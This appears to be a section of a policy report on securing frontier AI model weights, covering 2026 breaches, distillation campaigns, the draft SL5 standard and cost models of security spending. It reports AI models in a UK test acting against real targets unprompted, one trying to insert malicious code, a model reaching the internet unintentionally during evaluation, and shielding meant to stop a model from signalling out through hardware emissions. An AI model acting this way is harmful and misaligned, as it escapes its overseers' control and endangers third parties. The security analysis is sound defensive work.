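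Ding took the kind of knowledge that helps a country build better data centers, not model weights. That knowledge should stay useful for longer than a model would. Google did not discover the copying until late 2023, months after he had finished. A limit on outbound data would not have helped, because documents are tiny compared with weights.

An earlier breach at OpenAI followed a similar pattern. In 2023 a hacker got into an internal forum where employees discussed their technology, but not into the systems where the company builds and stores its models. According to IAPS, OpenAI judged that the hacker was acting alone, without ties to a foreign government, and chose not to notify the authorities. The public learned of the breach from The New York Times in 2024.

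In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data collection platform and obtained a key to Anthropic's models. The key gave them access to the unreleased Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic shut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it. According to ai.rud.is, the contractors got no weights or customer data, but they could use the model and collect its answers. The possibility of distillation is thezvi's main worry about the incident, although Anthropic reviewed the logs and considers the risk low.

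Two more cases followed in October. On October 9, police arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in a conference room used by executives (TechSpot, *OpenAI employee arrested*, 2026). He has pleaded not guilty. OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed its weights, but if the accusation is true, the device could still have recorded plans and methods.

In the other case, the security startup Cathedral used AI agents to enter Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours. According to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026), Cathedral said the agents had reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but said the agents had not reached weights, source code or customers' conversations. It accused Cathedral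 of overstating the risk and breaking Anthropic's rules for outside security testers. Cathedral said it had followed research standards.

The weights were out of reach in this case, which counts somewhat in Anthropic's favor because it suggests that the company keeps its most valuable files apart from its ordinary office systems. But the agents belonged to a startup doing research, and a state would have more time and money. The agents also got in through another company's software, which is one of the routes a developer controls least.

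### The distillation campaigns

The largest known transfers of AI capability have come through the services that developers offer to customers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, three Chinese developers, of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security.

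Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes further campaigns by seven Chinese companies and gives totals for five of them. The daily averages in the table are the totals divided by the number of days, counting May to July as 92 days.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Daily average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
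| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

The total is about 190 million exchanges, some twelve times the number Anthropic disclosed in February, though part of the increase may come from better detection. Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful if it involves roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and brings a real improvement in abilities such as coding or hacking.

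The other two companies, SenseTime and MiniMax, collected transcripts indirectly, according to Anthropic. SenseTime bought them from vendors who had logged other people's conversations with Claude. MiniMax used a shell company to set up a service that resold access to American models.

These companies got Claude's answers and, in many cases, the reasoning behind them, but not its weights. Some also got engineering help. Alibaba, for example, used Claude to develop its own systems for training models. Anthropic says every campaign targeted publicly available models and that it has seen no attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview.

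The copying also exposed the companies' customers. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as their own models' work. One of these Moonshot customers was probably linked to the Chinese military and was analyzing surveillance footage of one person. That customer's data therefore reached an American company, though the customer presumably thought it would stay in China.

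In April 2026 the White House made a similar accusation. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote in a memo that foreign groups, mainly in China, were running industrial-scale campaigns to distill American models. The Chinese embassy in Washington called the accusations baseless and said China takes protecting intellectual property seriously.

Outsiders can't easily settle the dispute. Anthropic says it attributes the campaigns to particular companies with high confidence, but it competes with those companies and holds the account records itself. The copying is probably real and large, because Anthropic's description is detailed and both OpenAI and Google have described distillation attacks on their own models. The evidence is less clear on how much the copying contributed to each Chinese model.

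One episode shows why a government should look at the whole industry. Zhipu first tried to distill the hacking skills of Fable, Anthropic's best publicly available model, but stronger safeguards made the results worse. Its researchers then got help from an older Claude model and another American company's leading model, which they chose because they judged the safeguards there to be weaker.

### Why the lack of a confirmed theft proves little

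According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by an international group of experts, no theft of frontier weights had been publicly confirmed as of December 2025. That still appears to be true a year later. None of the 2026 incidents described above involved a confirmed loss of weights, and the Financial Times reported weak defenses rather than a theft.

RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which the weights of one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently, citing news reports about Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in early 2024. In both cases the developer had given the files to selected outsiders before they appeared online, so nobody had to break into a guarded server to get them.

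The clean record offers little reassurance because a theft might go undetected. Chinese state hackers have stayed inside critical American networks for months or even years before anyone noticed, according to IAPS. Developers can also take a long time to notice their own mistakes. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic ran the traffic of about 50,000 outside workers, some 133 million exchanges, without the filters that block dangerous biology questions. The setting that switched off the filters also stopped Anthropic from recording what they would have flagged. In another case, a model had unintended internet access 141,006 times during an evaluation. thezvi points out that Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to look back.

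A company that detects a theft may keep quiet. IAPS notes that most AI companies had no duty to report security incidents, and OpenAI was free to stay silent, as it did in 2023. Intelligence agencies that learn of a theft through their own spying also have reason to keep it secret.

A year without news of a model theft is weak evidence that none happened, unless the government has good reason to think that thefts become public. Suppose, for illustration, that a government initially puts the chance that someone stole a frontier model last year at 20 percent. If the public would hear about such a theft only 25 percent of the time, a year without news should lower the estimate only to about 16 percent. If the public would hear about it 80 percent of the time, the estimate should fall to about 5 percent.

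Anthropic makes a similar argument about hijacked AI agents. It says that if criminals could reliably hijack agents, they would already be doing so on a large scale to get free computing, and no such operation seems to have succeeded. The argument works better there because many people would want to do this and the victims would notice the bills. Few groups could steal weights for a state, and all of them would want to keep it secret.

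Silence is always at least slight evidence against a theft, even by a skilled thief. Evidence from Chinese companies also points against a theft. Alibaba would have had little reason to send up to 3 million requests a day through fraudulent accounts if it already had the weights of the models it was copying, and Chinese models remain months behind American ones. But an intelligence service could still have taken a model and kept it from the companies, perhaps for use in hacking.

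### Why the exposure is growing

Even a complete past record would be a poor guide, because the attackers are changing. Anthropic describes hacking operations in which AI did most of the work. In one, a Russian espionage group targeted more than 20 organizations and used AI agents to rebuild its tools whenever security software detected them. In another, criminals broke into a software provider and used AI agents to extract the data of about 200 of its customers. Anthropic says that a year earlier such campaigns would have needed many skilled people, and that none of these attackers were using its strongest models.

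Stronger models go further. The UK's AI Security Institute ran one hacking challenge 122 times on several models, with internet access and without the usual safeguards. In ten runs, the models acted against real targets on their own initiative, according to ai.rud.is. In the most serious case, a model tried to slip malicious code into a public software project.

Because RAND defined its levels by the attackers they stop, a system can lose its rating even if nothing about it changes. If AI lets a criminal group work like a state agency, the measures that earned SL3 in 2024 may no longer be enough. Defenders can use the same tools to find and fix flaws, as OpenAI says it does, so AI could make systems either more or less secure. Anthropic believes models are improving faster than the defenses against attackers who use them.

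Progress in code-breaking could also weaken the encryption that protects stored models. According to ProtoThema, the US National Security Agency warned in early December 2026 that undisclosed discoveries by AI companies posed a significant threat to encryption, though US officials said the risk was neither immediate nor widespread. Foreign intelligence services may already be collecting encrypted data in the hope of reading it later. This is a serious danger for diplomatic secrets, which can stay sensitive for decades, but a smaller one for model weights, because a model decrypted years from now will be long out of date.

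Anthropic gives two more reasons to expect greater exposure, according to ai.rud.is. As the build-out continues, its models run on new computing capacity from providers with uneven security, some of it possibly in shared buildings or abroad. The company also expects stricter customer checks, like its defenses against distillation, to make stealing the weights more attractive.

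## Work out what stronger security costs

Stopping a leading state's hackers takes SL4 or SL5, at least one level above where OpenAI and Anthropic are now. Moving up requires spending on buildings, guards and special equipment. Strong security also slows research and delays new sites, and at SL5 it can keep a company from selling its best model to the public. These effects are probably a larger burden than the spending.

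### What each level adds

The early steps are cheap. In their study of algorithmic insights, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe levels 1 and 2 as basic hygiene that most companies could adopt quickly. Level 3 takes more work because a company has to sort its data by sensitivity, run a program to catch disloyal insiders, divide its network into separate parts and check its suppliers. With these measures in place, it can probably still run like an ordinary company.

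OpenAI had done some of this work by the middle of 2025. Babel's *FT*, a Ukrainian summary of a Financial Times report, describes computers cut off from the internet, fingerprint scans at the doors of some rooms, and a rule that nothing may connect to the internet without specific approval. Since the summer of 2024, the company had also restricted who could learn about new algorithms. While it was developing its o1 model, code-named Strawberry, employees had to check that a colleague belonged to the "Strawberry tent" before discussing the project in a shared office. Even so, OpenAI is no higher than SL3.

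To go past SL3, a company has to change how it works. Rosen, the former White House official, says OpenAI and Anthropic would have to isolate their systems from outside networks, control their supply chains more tightly and let fewer employees see sensitive information (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, 2026). She also warns that these steps cost money and may slow development, ynet reports. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list stricter measures for levels 4 and 5, including isolated facilities with shielding against electronic emissions, background checks to government standards, suppliers who each know only part of the whole, and limits on researchers' travel and communication. Companies may be unable to do some of this without government help.

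In *Security*, a conference talk on data centers and model weights, Thiergart (2025) said that SL5, unlike the levels below it, will require industry and government to work together. Lisa Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that wants frontier developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. Security engineers from those developers worked on the task force's draft standard with government specialists and data center operators.

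Thiergart and colleagues do not estimate the cost of any requirement in their draft. The draft covers only the measures that take years to prepare, and they plan to build the full standard on the rules that the US Defense Department applies to cloud systems holding secret information. SL5 would therefore cost more than a cloud system that meets those rules.

### An isolated network

The draft starts with an air gap, meaning that the developer trains and uses its most sensitive models on a network with no connection to the outside world. Within that network, smaller isolated areas called weight enclaves contain every system that handles the weights directly. The rest of the network is for research that needs the model's outputs but not its weights. Each enclave has to fit in a single building.

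Someone has to test each program and sign it with a cryptographic key before it can run in an enclave, and nobody may write and run code there interactively. This would inconvenience researchers who study what happens inside a model, because they work by trying a small change, looking at the result and trying another. Thiergart and colleagues try to limit the disruption by letting researchers, and AI models doing research, run untested experiments elsewhere on the network, on machines with few privileges.

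Developers also constantly bring in text, code and software updates from outside, and an attacker can hide something in them that corrupts a model during training. The draft would hold all incoming data in a separate staging area while automated tools screen it and a person reviews what the tools flag. Thiergart and colleagues say that even the best current screening methods are not good enough against sophisticated attackers, and they count this among their main open questions. A company could therefore pay for the whole process, accept the delay, and still let a poisoned dataset through.

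The air gap also means that a developer can't sell access to a model kept on an SL5 network, because no part of the network is publicly accessible. Thiergart and colleagues accept this because they mainly have in mind a company close to automating AI research, whose best model earns more from internal use than from public sales. Some models, such as Anthropic's Model 2, are already intended only for internal use, so moving them behind an air gap wouldn't reduce sales. If a company wants to sell a model, SL5 could cost it all the revenue the model would have earned.

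### The outbound limit

The model's answers still have to leave the enclave, even if only to reach researchers in the same company. The draft therefore includes a hardware limit on outbound data at the boundary. An intruder who takes over the software can't raise the limit, and it works even if nobody notices the theft.

A model whose weights fill 10 terabytes, or 80 trillion bits, takes about 22 hours to copy out at 1 gigabit (one billion bits) per second. At 10 megabits per second, a hundredth of that speed, copying takes about 93 days, so the stolen model is three months old by the time it is complete. If the rival is six and a half months behind and can't use the model until the last part arrives, the total loss falls from 21 lead-months to about six. A cap of 5 megabits per second stretches the theft to about six months and cuts the loss to almost nothing.

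| Cap on outgoing data | Time to copy 10 terabytes | Loss from the theft | 500-word answers the cap lets out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 22 hours | 21 lead-months | 42,000 per second |
| 100 megabits per second | 9 days | 19 lead-months | 4,200 per second |
| 10 megabits per second | 93 days | 6 lead-months | 420 per second |
| 5 megabits per second | 185 days | Almost none | 210 per second |

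The last column assumes about 3,000 bytes for each answer. At that size, even a cap of 10 megabits per second would allow about 36 million answers a day, which is plenty for a company's own staff but too few for the largest public services. The cap restricts other work more. A one-megabyte image uses as much of the cap as about 330 written answers. Backing up the model to another site over the network becomes impossible, because a backup requires the same transfer as a theft. Researchers who record a model's internal calculations can easily produce more data than the model's answers contain.

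Thiergart and colleagues suggest ways to work within the cap. Developers can move systems that need a lot of data into the enclave. They can also remove the model's reasoning from answers before they leave, combine results, or send out only the plan for an experiment and have a weaker model outside carry it out. The cap works only if the weights are much larger than everything that has to cross the boundary. Otherwise, the developer needs another defense.

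The draft does not set a speed cap, and choosing one is harder than it looks from the table because a thief can shrink the weights by rounding each number. Storing them in 4 bits instead of 16 cuts the file to a quarter of its size and the 93 days to about 23, with some loss of quality. A developer should base the cap on the size of the smallest copy worth stealing.

### Training spread over several sites

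The bandwidth cap hurts training across several sites most. Developers want to train this way because it is easier to find power for several medium-sized sites than for one enormous one. The sites all train the same model and regularly send each other updates, which are about as large as the model itself unless compressed. Sending one 10-terabyte update a day requires a connection of about 930 megabits per second, which is fast enough for a thief to take the whole model in a day.

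The draft therefore bars direct network connections between enclaves at different sites. Data that exceeds the cap must travel on encrypted drives, with guards or other physical protection. Thiergart and colleagues admit that these rules may make training across several sites infeasible, or at least very different from current practice. Their one example, which they call speculative, is a form of reinforcement learning in which couriers carry the updates between sites once a day.

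The draft leaves open whether the ban on sending model weights between sites is necessary. For less sensitive links between sites, it calls for two encryption devices in a row, from different manufacturers, so that one company's mistake doesn't expose the traffic. Whether such a link could carry weights and still withstand attacks by a leading state is another of the main open questions. If it could, developers would save a great deal of money. If not, a country that wants SL5 for training would need at least one site large enough to train a frontier model by itself.

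### Shielded buildings

The draft requires every computer on the SL5 network, including those in offices far from the data center, to be inside a "Red Zone". These zones follow ICD 705, the US intelligence community's rules for rooms where people handle its most sensitive material. The walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken shell with soundproofing and, where safety codes allow, no windows. Shielding keeps radio signals in, and power equipment hides changes in the electricity the computers draw. The draft bans wireless devices, cameras and microphones. People enter through a small chamber with interlocking doors, so nobody can slip in behind a colleague.

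The racks that hold the weights need a second shield that weakens signals by 100 decibels across a wide range of frequencies, letting through one ten-billionth of their power. The shield backs up the building's own shielding. It also addresses Thiergart and colleagues' worry that an advanced model might learn to communicate with someone outside by varying the emissions of its own hardware. Any cable that carries enclave traffic out of the Red Zone has to run through hardened, alarmed conduit even if the traffic is encrypted, a stricter requirement than the intelligence community's usual rule.

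These rules were written for rooms, and a data center hall is much larger. Pipes, ducts and power lines have to enter the hall without compromising its shell, while the building gets rid of enormous amounts of heat. How much this adds to construction costs depends on whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building, or whether a weaker shield on the racks would do. The draft leaves these questions open. The cost also depends on the threat, since a developer concerned only about stolen weights can follow fewer of the rules than one that also fears sabotage or the loss of its methods.

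Delay probably adds more to the cost than the materials do. If a year's delay to a 100-megawatt site costs an estimated $540 million, each month costs about $45 million. At the same cost per megawatt, three extra months for shielding and inspection at a one-gigawatt site would cost roughly $1.35 billion. The three months are only an assumption, but the result shows why a developer would want to know the rules before pouring concrete.

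### Guards, vetting and hiring

Two fully vetted people have to be present in a Red Zone at all times. Filling one position around the clock takes more than four people on 40-hour weeks, so filling both takes eight or nine. If a campus had ten Red Zone halls and employed 100 people for this at $300,000 each, it would spend $30 million a year, about a third of one percent of the cost of a one-gigawatt site.

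Stronger security makes it harder to find people who qualify. The draft sorts every job into five sensitivity levels. All employees fill out a long disclosure form modeled on the US government's form for security clearances, and at the upper two levels investigators also interview them and their references. From level 3 up, staff must report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. Those at level 4 must also give notice of travel, and those at level 5, who look after the weights, accept restrictions on what they do after leaving. The company repeats the checks every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest.

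Only people vetted to level 5, the highest level, may enter a Red Zone without an escort. Because every computer on the SL5 network is in a Red Zone, this rule, taken literally, covers the researchers who use the network as well as the technicians who maintain the machines. Each of them would need level 5 vetting or a constant escort who had it. Unless the drafters relax the rule, vetting will extend to far more of the company than the few people who handle weights.

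Many of those researchers are not US citizens. Thiergart said in her talk that foreign nationals make up an extremely high share of the technical staff at American AI companies, and that some hold positions nobody else could fill. She also said that US clearances take too long for the industry. Her only number is an informal guess about East Asian staff at one company, which doesn't show how many are foreign citizens. But her general point is hard to dispute. She concludes that the country needs a new kind of screening that foreign researchers can pass.

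A rule that admitted only citizens would also create a security risk. Researchers who lost their jobs would take what they know to their next employer, possibly abroad. Babel mentions worries about growing xenophobia in American technology companies. A company that treats employees as suspects because of their origin may drive out people who would pass any fair check.

Private vetting has limits even for citizens, because a company can't search government records. The draft leaves open whether private vetting can ever be enough for SL5 or whether the government will have to take part through classified contracts, shared information or new laws. It also doesn't settle how to screen people from other countries to the same standard, and it notes that laws in Illinois and California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, may prevent some of the monitoring it calls for. The draft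 lets a company's own security chief certify its buildings, but leaves open how much such a certificate is worth.

The engineers also need to work near somewhere they are willing to live. Thiergart thinks it would be extremely hard to get them to move to the desert, where developers can find land for large data centers. The draft allows offices in cities such as San Francisco to join the network over encrypted links. That solves the location problem, but each office then becomes a Red Zone too.

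### Why secrecy about methods costs more

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted experts, reviewed the literature and looked for gaps to work out how a company could protect its algorithmic insights. They describe an example security system suited to each of their five levels. They also list 44 routes to obtaining the insights. The experts rated the routes that rely on people, such as a careless remark at a conference or a conversation with a friend, as highly feasible for every kind of attacker, from amateurs to leading states.

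In their view, the main defense is compartmentalization, which means giving people only the information their work requires. It starts at level 2 and gets stricter with each level. At levels 4 and 5, they expect it to conflict with productivity more than protecting the weights does, because it restricts everyone's daily work rather than access to one file. They also say these measures would be added to the protection of the weights, so a company that wants both has to pay for both.

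Thiergart said in 2025 that the extreme compartmentalization typical of secret government programs would be prohibitively expensive for AI companies, which have to keep innovating at a competitive pace. OpenAI's tents are a milder version, since they separate projects but let the people inside each one talk freely. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave it to the companies to decide which insights deserve the stricter treatment.

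A small loss of research speed soon becomes expensive. Better methods have halved the computing needed for a given result about every eight months, which over a year is like having 2.8 times as many chips. If secrecy slowed that progress by a tenth, the yearly gain would fall to about 2.5 times. For the developer, that would be like losing about 10 percent of its chips after one year and about 19 percent after two. A tenth of a one-gigawatt site costs $850 million a year, nearly 30 times the assumed bill for guards.

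This probably overstates the loss, because a developer also benefits from methods that others publish, which its own secrecy doesn't affect. But even if only a third of its progress came from its own research, the first-year loss would be nearly $300 million. A government that counts only the price of walls and guards will therefore miss most of the cost.

### Anthropic's six weeks

Anthropic is the clearest case of a developer losing time to stronger security. In October 2026 the company told investors that it had delayed the start of pre-training, the long first stage of making a model, by more than a month to strengthen its defenses against the theft of weights and intellectual property. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that the company warned such pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors.

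Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a longer figure for the delay in his November 30 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would last at least six weeks, from November to January, and longer if the company wasn't satisfied by then. No incident had prompted the delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The company wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety."

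Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* describes how Anthropic is using the delay. It has set up highly restricted computing clusters to train and run its most sensitive models, and it plans to move more of its research into similar clusters to protect its methods. It has found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. Dozens of technical employees have moved to work on security and other kinds of safety, and more than 100 others, including some team leaders, are joining them. Most of the earlier group came from the teams that train and run models, so the move takes away some of the people who would have built the next one.

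Only part of the six-week delay should count as a cost of security, because Anthropic is also using the time to work on alignment, or making a model behave as people intend. The chips are also still in use. Profile's *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель* cites a note in the essay saying that smaller-scale work continues and will recover some of the lost time, though far from all of it. A one-gigawatt site costs about $1 billion over six weeks. Anthropic's loss is presumably well below what it pays for its chips over that period, but a late product could add to it.

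Amodei calls a six-week delay substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is also about a fifth of the American lead over China. The country loses much less than that when only one company waits, because another American developer may release an equally good model in the meantime. Anthropic therefore has more reason than the government to worry about the delay, just as it has less reason to worry about a theft. If every American developer had to stop for the same six weeks, the country could lose the full fifth of its lead.

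Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, by a blogger critical of Anthropic, raises a fair doubt about all these figures. Nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see training begin. The blogger still believes that Anthropic did delay something, since a false statement to investors carries legal risk. He adds that the company's products kept coming out on schedule and that investors didn't treat the delay as a cost. The shares closed 15.9 percent higher on the day of the essay, according to WPXI, though part of that rise may have come from index funds that had to buy the stock that day.

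The six weeks also don't cover the whole move from SL3 to SL4, which is likely to require more. Anthropic's restricted clusters are a step toward the kind of enclave in the draft standard, but the Financial Times reported on the company's weaknesses four days after the essay came out.

### What could make it cheaper

AI is already making some of the work cheaper. Anthropic is replacing software from other companies with its own, so that attackers have fewer outside suppliers they can exploit to reach it. Its Claude models help write the replacements, which would otherwise take many more engineers. Thiergart has proposed going further and radically simplifying the systems that train models, on the principle that every additional part gives an attacker another way in. In 2025 she still listed the design of such a system as an unsolved problem.

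Better chips could save more. In an ordinary server, the main processor controls the AI chips and can read their memory, so an intruder who takes over the server may be able to copy the weights. The draft calls for chips that receive the weights encrypted and block the server's access to their memory before decrypting them. The chips would then do their calculations and encrypt the results before restoring the server's access, so the intruder would see only encrypted data. Developers could worry less about the rest of the server's software, though the draft would still require their other defenses.

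Current products fall short of this. Nvidia's Blackwell chips can isolate their memory, but they depend on a protected area of the server's main processor to do it, and the company's security promises exclude physical attacks. An attacker might also combine small, approved operations that are each harmless into a sequence that leaks the weights.

Thiergart and colleagues see two ways to prevent that. The first is to have the chip's built-in software check that operations run in an approved order. Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design for Huawei's AI chips, does this and leaves the main processor out of the trusted part of the system. The second is for the developer to bundle operations into larger blocks, verify that no combination of the blocks leaks anything, and run only those blocks. This works without the chipmaker's help, but it makes the developer's own software more complicated.

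Chipmakers need years to add security features, and customers have to ask for them before a design goes to the factory. According to the draft, it is uncertain whether suitable chips will be available in time to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. It is also unclear whether either method of checking operations can handle everything a developer does with a model, from training it to studying how it works.

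## Set the amount to spend on security

More security is worthwhile as long as it harms the country less than the thefts it prevents would. A government can measure both harms in months of lead or in dollars. Months are better for comparing theft with delay, because both shorten the lead. Dollars are better for setting a company's budget, and the calculation in dollars shows why a company left to itself will probably spend too little on security. The two calculations in this section use round numbers for illustration and are not forecasts. They are most useful for finding the assumptions that would change the answer.

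### A calculation in months

Let L be the lead in months, d the delay in months that security causes, p the chance of a theft during the year, and f the share of the lead that a theft removes. Then:

expected lead = (L − d) × (1 − p × f)

Suppose L is 6 months, slightly below the current estimate of six and a half, and f is 0.8. Without extra security, p is 0.5 and the expected lead is 6 × (1 − 0.4), or 3.6 months. Now suppose strong security cuts p to 0.1 but delays every American developer by a month and a half, about as long as Anthropic was delayed. The expected lead is then 4.5 × (1 − 0.08), or 4.14 months, a little over two weeks longer than without the extra security.

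Extra security raises the average expected lead by only about two weeks, but it also makes losing most of the lead much less likely. Without it, the country has an even chance of keeping a six-month lead or falling to 1.2 months. With it, the country has a nine in ten chance of keeping 4.5 months and a one in ten chance of falling to 0.9. A government that mainly wants to avoid losing its lead should value security more than the two-week gain alone would justify.

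Small changes in the assumptions reverse the result. Security is no longer worthwhile if the delay exceeds about 2.1 months, if the chance of theft without it is below about 39 percent, or if it fails to bring that chance below 25 percent. The table shows the result, in months, of changing each assumption separately.

| Assumption changed | Expected lead without extra security | Expected lead with security | Longest delay worth accepting |
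|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | 4.14 | 2.1 |
| The lead is 3 months | 1.8 | 1.38 | 1.0 |
| The lead is 13 months | 7.8 | 10.58 | 4.5 |
| A theft removes a quarter of the lead | 5.25 | 4.39 | 0.6 |
| A theft removes the whole lead | 3.0 | 4.05 | 2.7 |
| The chance of theft starts at 20 percent | 5.04 | 4.14 | 0.5 |
| Security cuts the chance only to 30 percent | 3.6 | 3.42 | 1.3 |

The share f is easy to get wrong. When the lead is six months, a single theft removes only 18 of the year's 72 lead-months, because the stolen copy ages. That makes f 0.25, and a delay of more than about 19 days would lose more than it saved. A value of 0.8 fits a thief who keeps his access and copies several models in a row, or one whose stolen model speeds up his own research. Anyone who wants the whole industry to accept a six-week delay has to believe that one of these cases is likely.

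A longer lead justifies a longer delay. If American developers stopped rivals from distilling their models and their lead grew to 13 months, they could justify waiting four and a half months for the same protection. With a three-month lead, they could justify waiting only one month. A country with a close rival can therefore justify the least delay to add protection, even though it may feel the most threatened.

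The formula overstates how much security work shortens the lead, because it treats the whole delay as permanent. In practice developers recover some of the lost time, and Chinese developers who distill American models would also slow down if those models arrived late. But the example probably understates the delay. It assumes that six weeks of work is enough to cut the chance of theft from 50 percent to 10 percent, and moving from SL3 to SL4 probably takes longer.

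### A calculation in dollars

Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb of the University of Maryland published the standard model of security spending in 2002. It has a company choose how much to spend on protecting one set of information. Let H be the loss from a breach, v the chance of a breach with no extra spending, z the amount spent, and S(z, v) the chance of a breach after spending z. The company chooses z to make this as large as possible:

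net benefit = (v − S(z, v)) × H − z

Gordon and Loeb assume that each extra dollar spent on security lowers the chance of a breach, but by less than the dollar before. The company should stop when one more dollar of security would reduce its expected loss by exactly one dollar.

Suppose a developer would lose $10 billion if someone stole its best model. That is about one percent of the $965 billion valuation at which Anthropic raised money (Anthropic, 2026). Suppose also that the chance of a theft is 0.5/(2z + 1), where z is security spending in billions of dollars. With no spending, the chance is 50 percent. Spending $500 million cuts it to 25 percent, and spending another $1 billion cuts it to 12.5 percent.

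The developer wants to minimize the total of expected loss and spending, which is 5/(2z + 1) + z. The total is smallest when (2z + 1)² equals 10, so the best amount to spend is about $1.08 billion. Spending that much lowers the chance of theft to about 16 percent and the expected loss from $5 billion to $1.58 billion. At the cost of delay given earlier, a one-gigawatt site loses $1.08 billion by opening about ten weeks late, so delay alone could use up the whole budget.

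Gordon and Loeb's best-known result is that, for the two families of breach functions they studied, the best amount to spend never exceeds 1/e, or about 37 percent, of the expected loss. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) repeats this result and extends the model, which originally held all its parameters constant, to attacks that come in bursts. In the example, this ceiling is $1.84 billion, and the best amount is 22 percent of the expected loss.

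The ceiling comes from the case where every dollar removes the same percentage of the remaining chance of a loss. If x is that percentage, written as a fraction, times the expected loss, then the best share of the expected loss to spend is ln(x)/x, which reaches its maximum of 1/e when x equals e. If later dollars remove a smaller percentage than earlier ones, the best share is lower. Yuliy Baryshnikov and Marc Lelarge separately proved that the ceiling holds whenever the percentage removed per dollar never rises with spending, a property mathematicians call log-convexity.

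The 37 percent limit doesn't hold for every breach function. Jan Willemson showed in 2006 that some functions justify spending half of the expected loss, and that spending nearly all of it can be reasonable if one relaxes Gordon and Loeb's assumptions slightly. Security against a leading state may well be an exception. Suppose a finished enclave stopped such a state completely and a half-finished one did nothing. The developer in the example should then pay up to $5 billion, the entire expected loss, for a finished enclave and nothing for half of one. A government shouldn't use 37 percent as a limit on the budget for SL4 or SL5 unless it thinks partial protection works.

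### The difference between the company's loss and the country's

A theft would harm people other than the developer's shareholders. Suppose the whole country would lose $40 billion, including the developer's $10 billion. With the same breach function, the best amount to spend rises to about $2.66 billion, and the chance of theft falls to about 8 percent.

The developer has no reason to spend the extra $1.58 billion, because doing so would reduce its own expected loss by only about $790 million, leaving it about $790 million worse off. The same spending would reduce the country's expected loss by about $3.16 billion, twice the cost.

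The difference is greater when security is expensive. If a dollar bought a tenth as much protection, so that the chance of theft was 0.5/(0.2z + 1), the country's best amount would be $5 billion and the developer's would be zero. Moving beyond SL3 looks more like this second case, so a developer might rationally skip all the stricter measures even though the country would benefit from them.

Sella Nevo, who worked on RAND's 2024 study, makes a similar argument in a 2025 essay, *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, but without the mathematics. Nevo gives two reasons why companies spend too little. The first is externalities, harm that falls on others and that a company therefore leaves out of its decisions. If a foreign state planted a hidden weakness in a model for use in wartime, the company's profits would not suffer in peacetime. Cordes (2011), an economist at George Washington University,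 had already argued that externalities and the problem of paying for public goods encourage the private sector to invest too little in cybersecurity.

Nevo's other reason is that a company that spends heavily on security by itself falls behind competitors who don't. Its spending also protects the country less than it might expect. Suppose three developers have equally good models, and each has a one in five chance of losing its model to a thief this year. The chance that at least one of them does is about 49 percent. If one developer cuts its own chance to 2 percent, the country's chance falls only to about 37 percent. If all three do so, it falls to about 6 percent. These figures assume that the thief doesn't shift effort to the other two developers when one improves its security.

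*The Adversarial Discount* (Bono, 2026) argues that firms can spend too much on private defenses and too little on shared ones. A firm that hardens its systems benefits partly because attackers may go after someone else instead, which doesn't help the country. Detecting a campaign across many firms helps everyone, but no firm can do it alone, and each firm that contributes data gets only a share of the benefit. Bono offers this as an economic argument, not a proven result of his model. The argument fits frontier AI well, though, because a state that wants to steal one good model has only a handful of developers to target. A larger security budget may therefore do little good if each developer spends it separately.

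Company plans in 2025 were consistent with this. Nevo noted that Google DeepMind planned only SL2 protection for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, and that OpenAI's published framework did not commit it to any particular security level, even for very dangerous models. He wrote this before Anthropic changed its policy.

### Anthropic's change of policy

Anthropic published its first safety policy in September 2023. It set out the protections the company's models would need as they became more capable, and committed the company to pause if it could not put them in place in time. Anthropic dropped that commitment on February 24, 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) cites "a collective action problem" as the reason. The company argues that catastrophic risk depends on all developers, so if one stops to add protection while the others carry on, the developers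 with the weakest protection will set the pace.

Under the new policy, Anthropic will keep its existing ASL-3 protections regardless of what its competitors do. Security roughly at RAND's SL4 is now only a recommendation for the whole industry. One recommendation covers models that could help skilled teams make new biological or chemical weapons, and another covers models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, which suggests that the company is near the second threshold, although METR measured from 2024 rather than 2018.

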